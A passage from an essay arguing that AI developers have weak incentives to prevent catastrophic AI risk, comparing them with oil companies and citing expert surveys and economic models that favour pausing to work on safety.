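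AI companies' own exposure to a catastrophe gives them very little of the incentive they need to prevent it. A million employees and shareholders would be about 0.012 percent of the world's population, so a company that cared only about them would ignore nearly all the deaths. Personal incentives don't reliably favour caution either. For an executive who values her life at $10 million, a 1 percent risk of death is an expected loss of $100,000, which is trivial if the project could earn her $1 billion. Rich people would also be better able to protect themselves in disasters short of extinction. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the study of 272 experts, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that those best placed to reduce AI risks "are not the ones most likely to suffer the consequences".

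Sharing a danger doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others. A drunk driver risks his own life too, and nobody thinks this makes up for the risk to pedestrians, though it does suggest that he probably isn't expecting a crash. Developers' willingness to expose themselves to the risks of AI is likewise some evidence that they sincerely believe those risks are worth taking, but the people who choose to build AI are likely to be those who worry about it least or hope for the most from it.

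People can also avoid thinking about a danger that threatens their own families. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that he put off studying the subject partly because he feared it would leave him with responsibilities he didn't want. He wondered how he could face his small grandson if he came to believe that the risk was high and did nothing about it. The chief executive of an AI company has much stronger reasons to avoid the subject than Gowers, a mathematician with no such company to protect.

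So imposing the danger on outsiders is about as wrong when AI developers share it, but sharing it makes their opposition to regulation harder to excuse. Unlike companies that sell only oil, AI developers might all gain from a binding agreement to slow down, because they would live longer and could still sell AI. Many people in the field seem to want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models.

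### Slower or safer AI

Shue excuses an oil company for a while because people depend on oil and can't suddenly do without it. That excuse doesn't apply to training more capable AI models, since nobody yet depends on a model that doesn't exist. If developers stopped training them tomorrow, everybody could go on using the existing ones. However, more capable models might help to discover medicines that ill people need, which is a reason not to stop permanently.

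An oil company that wants to leave the oil business also has to become good at something else, which BP and Equinor found difficult. An AI developer can make a safer product with the staff and computers it already has. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could, in theory, slow down at any time. They list competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles, but none of these makes a slowdown impossible.

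Developers also seem not to have taken some cheap precautions. The 272 experts thought that 18 risks were more than 10 percent likely to turn catastrophic, and that cost-effective measures would reduce that number to 5. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that just 1 to 3 percent of publications on AI are about safety. In their model, society would give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using the very low estimate of risk associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

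Jones's 2024 model compares developing AI at a given risk with not developing it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of pausing to work on safety, and lets the economy grow without advanced AI in the meantime. Both changes reduce the risk that people should be willing to accept. A 10 percent risk may be tolerable if the alternative is never having the technology, but not if five more years of research would cut the risk to 1 percent.

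In one respect, an oil company has a better alternative than an AI developer, because engineers know how to build wind turbines and electric cars that do the work of oil with far lower emissions. Weil stresses that nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so no regulator could write rules that would guarantee its safety. A developer that promises safer AI may be unable to deliver it, but any developer can hold a model back until it has evidence that the model is safe.
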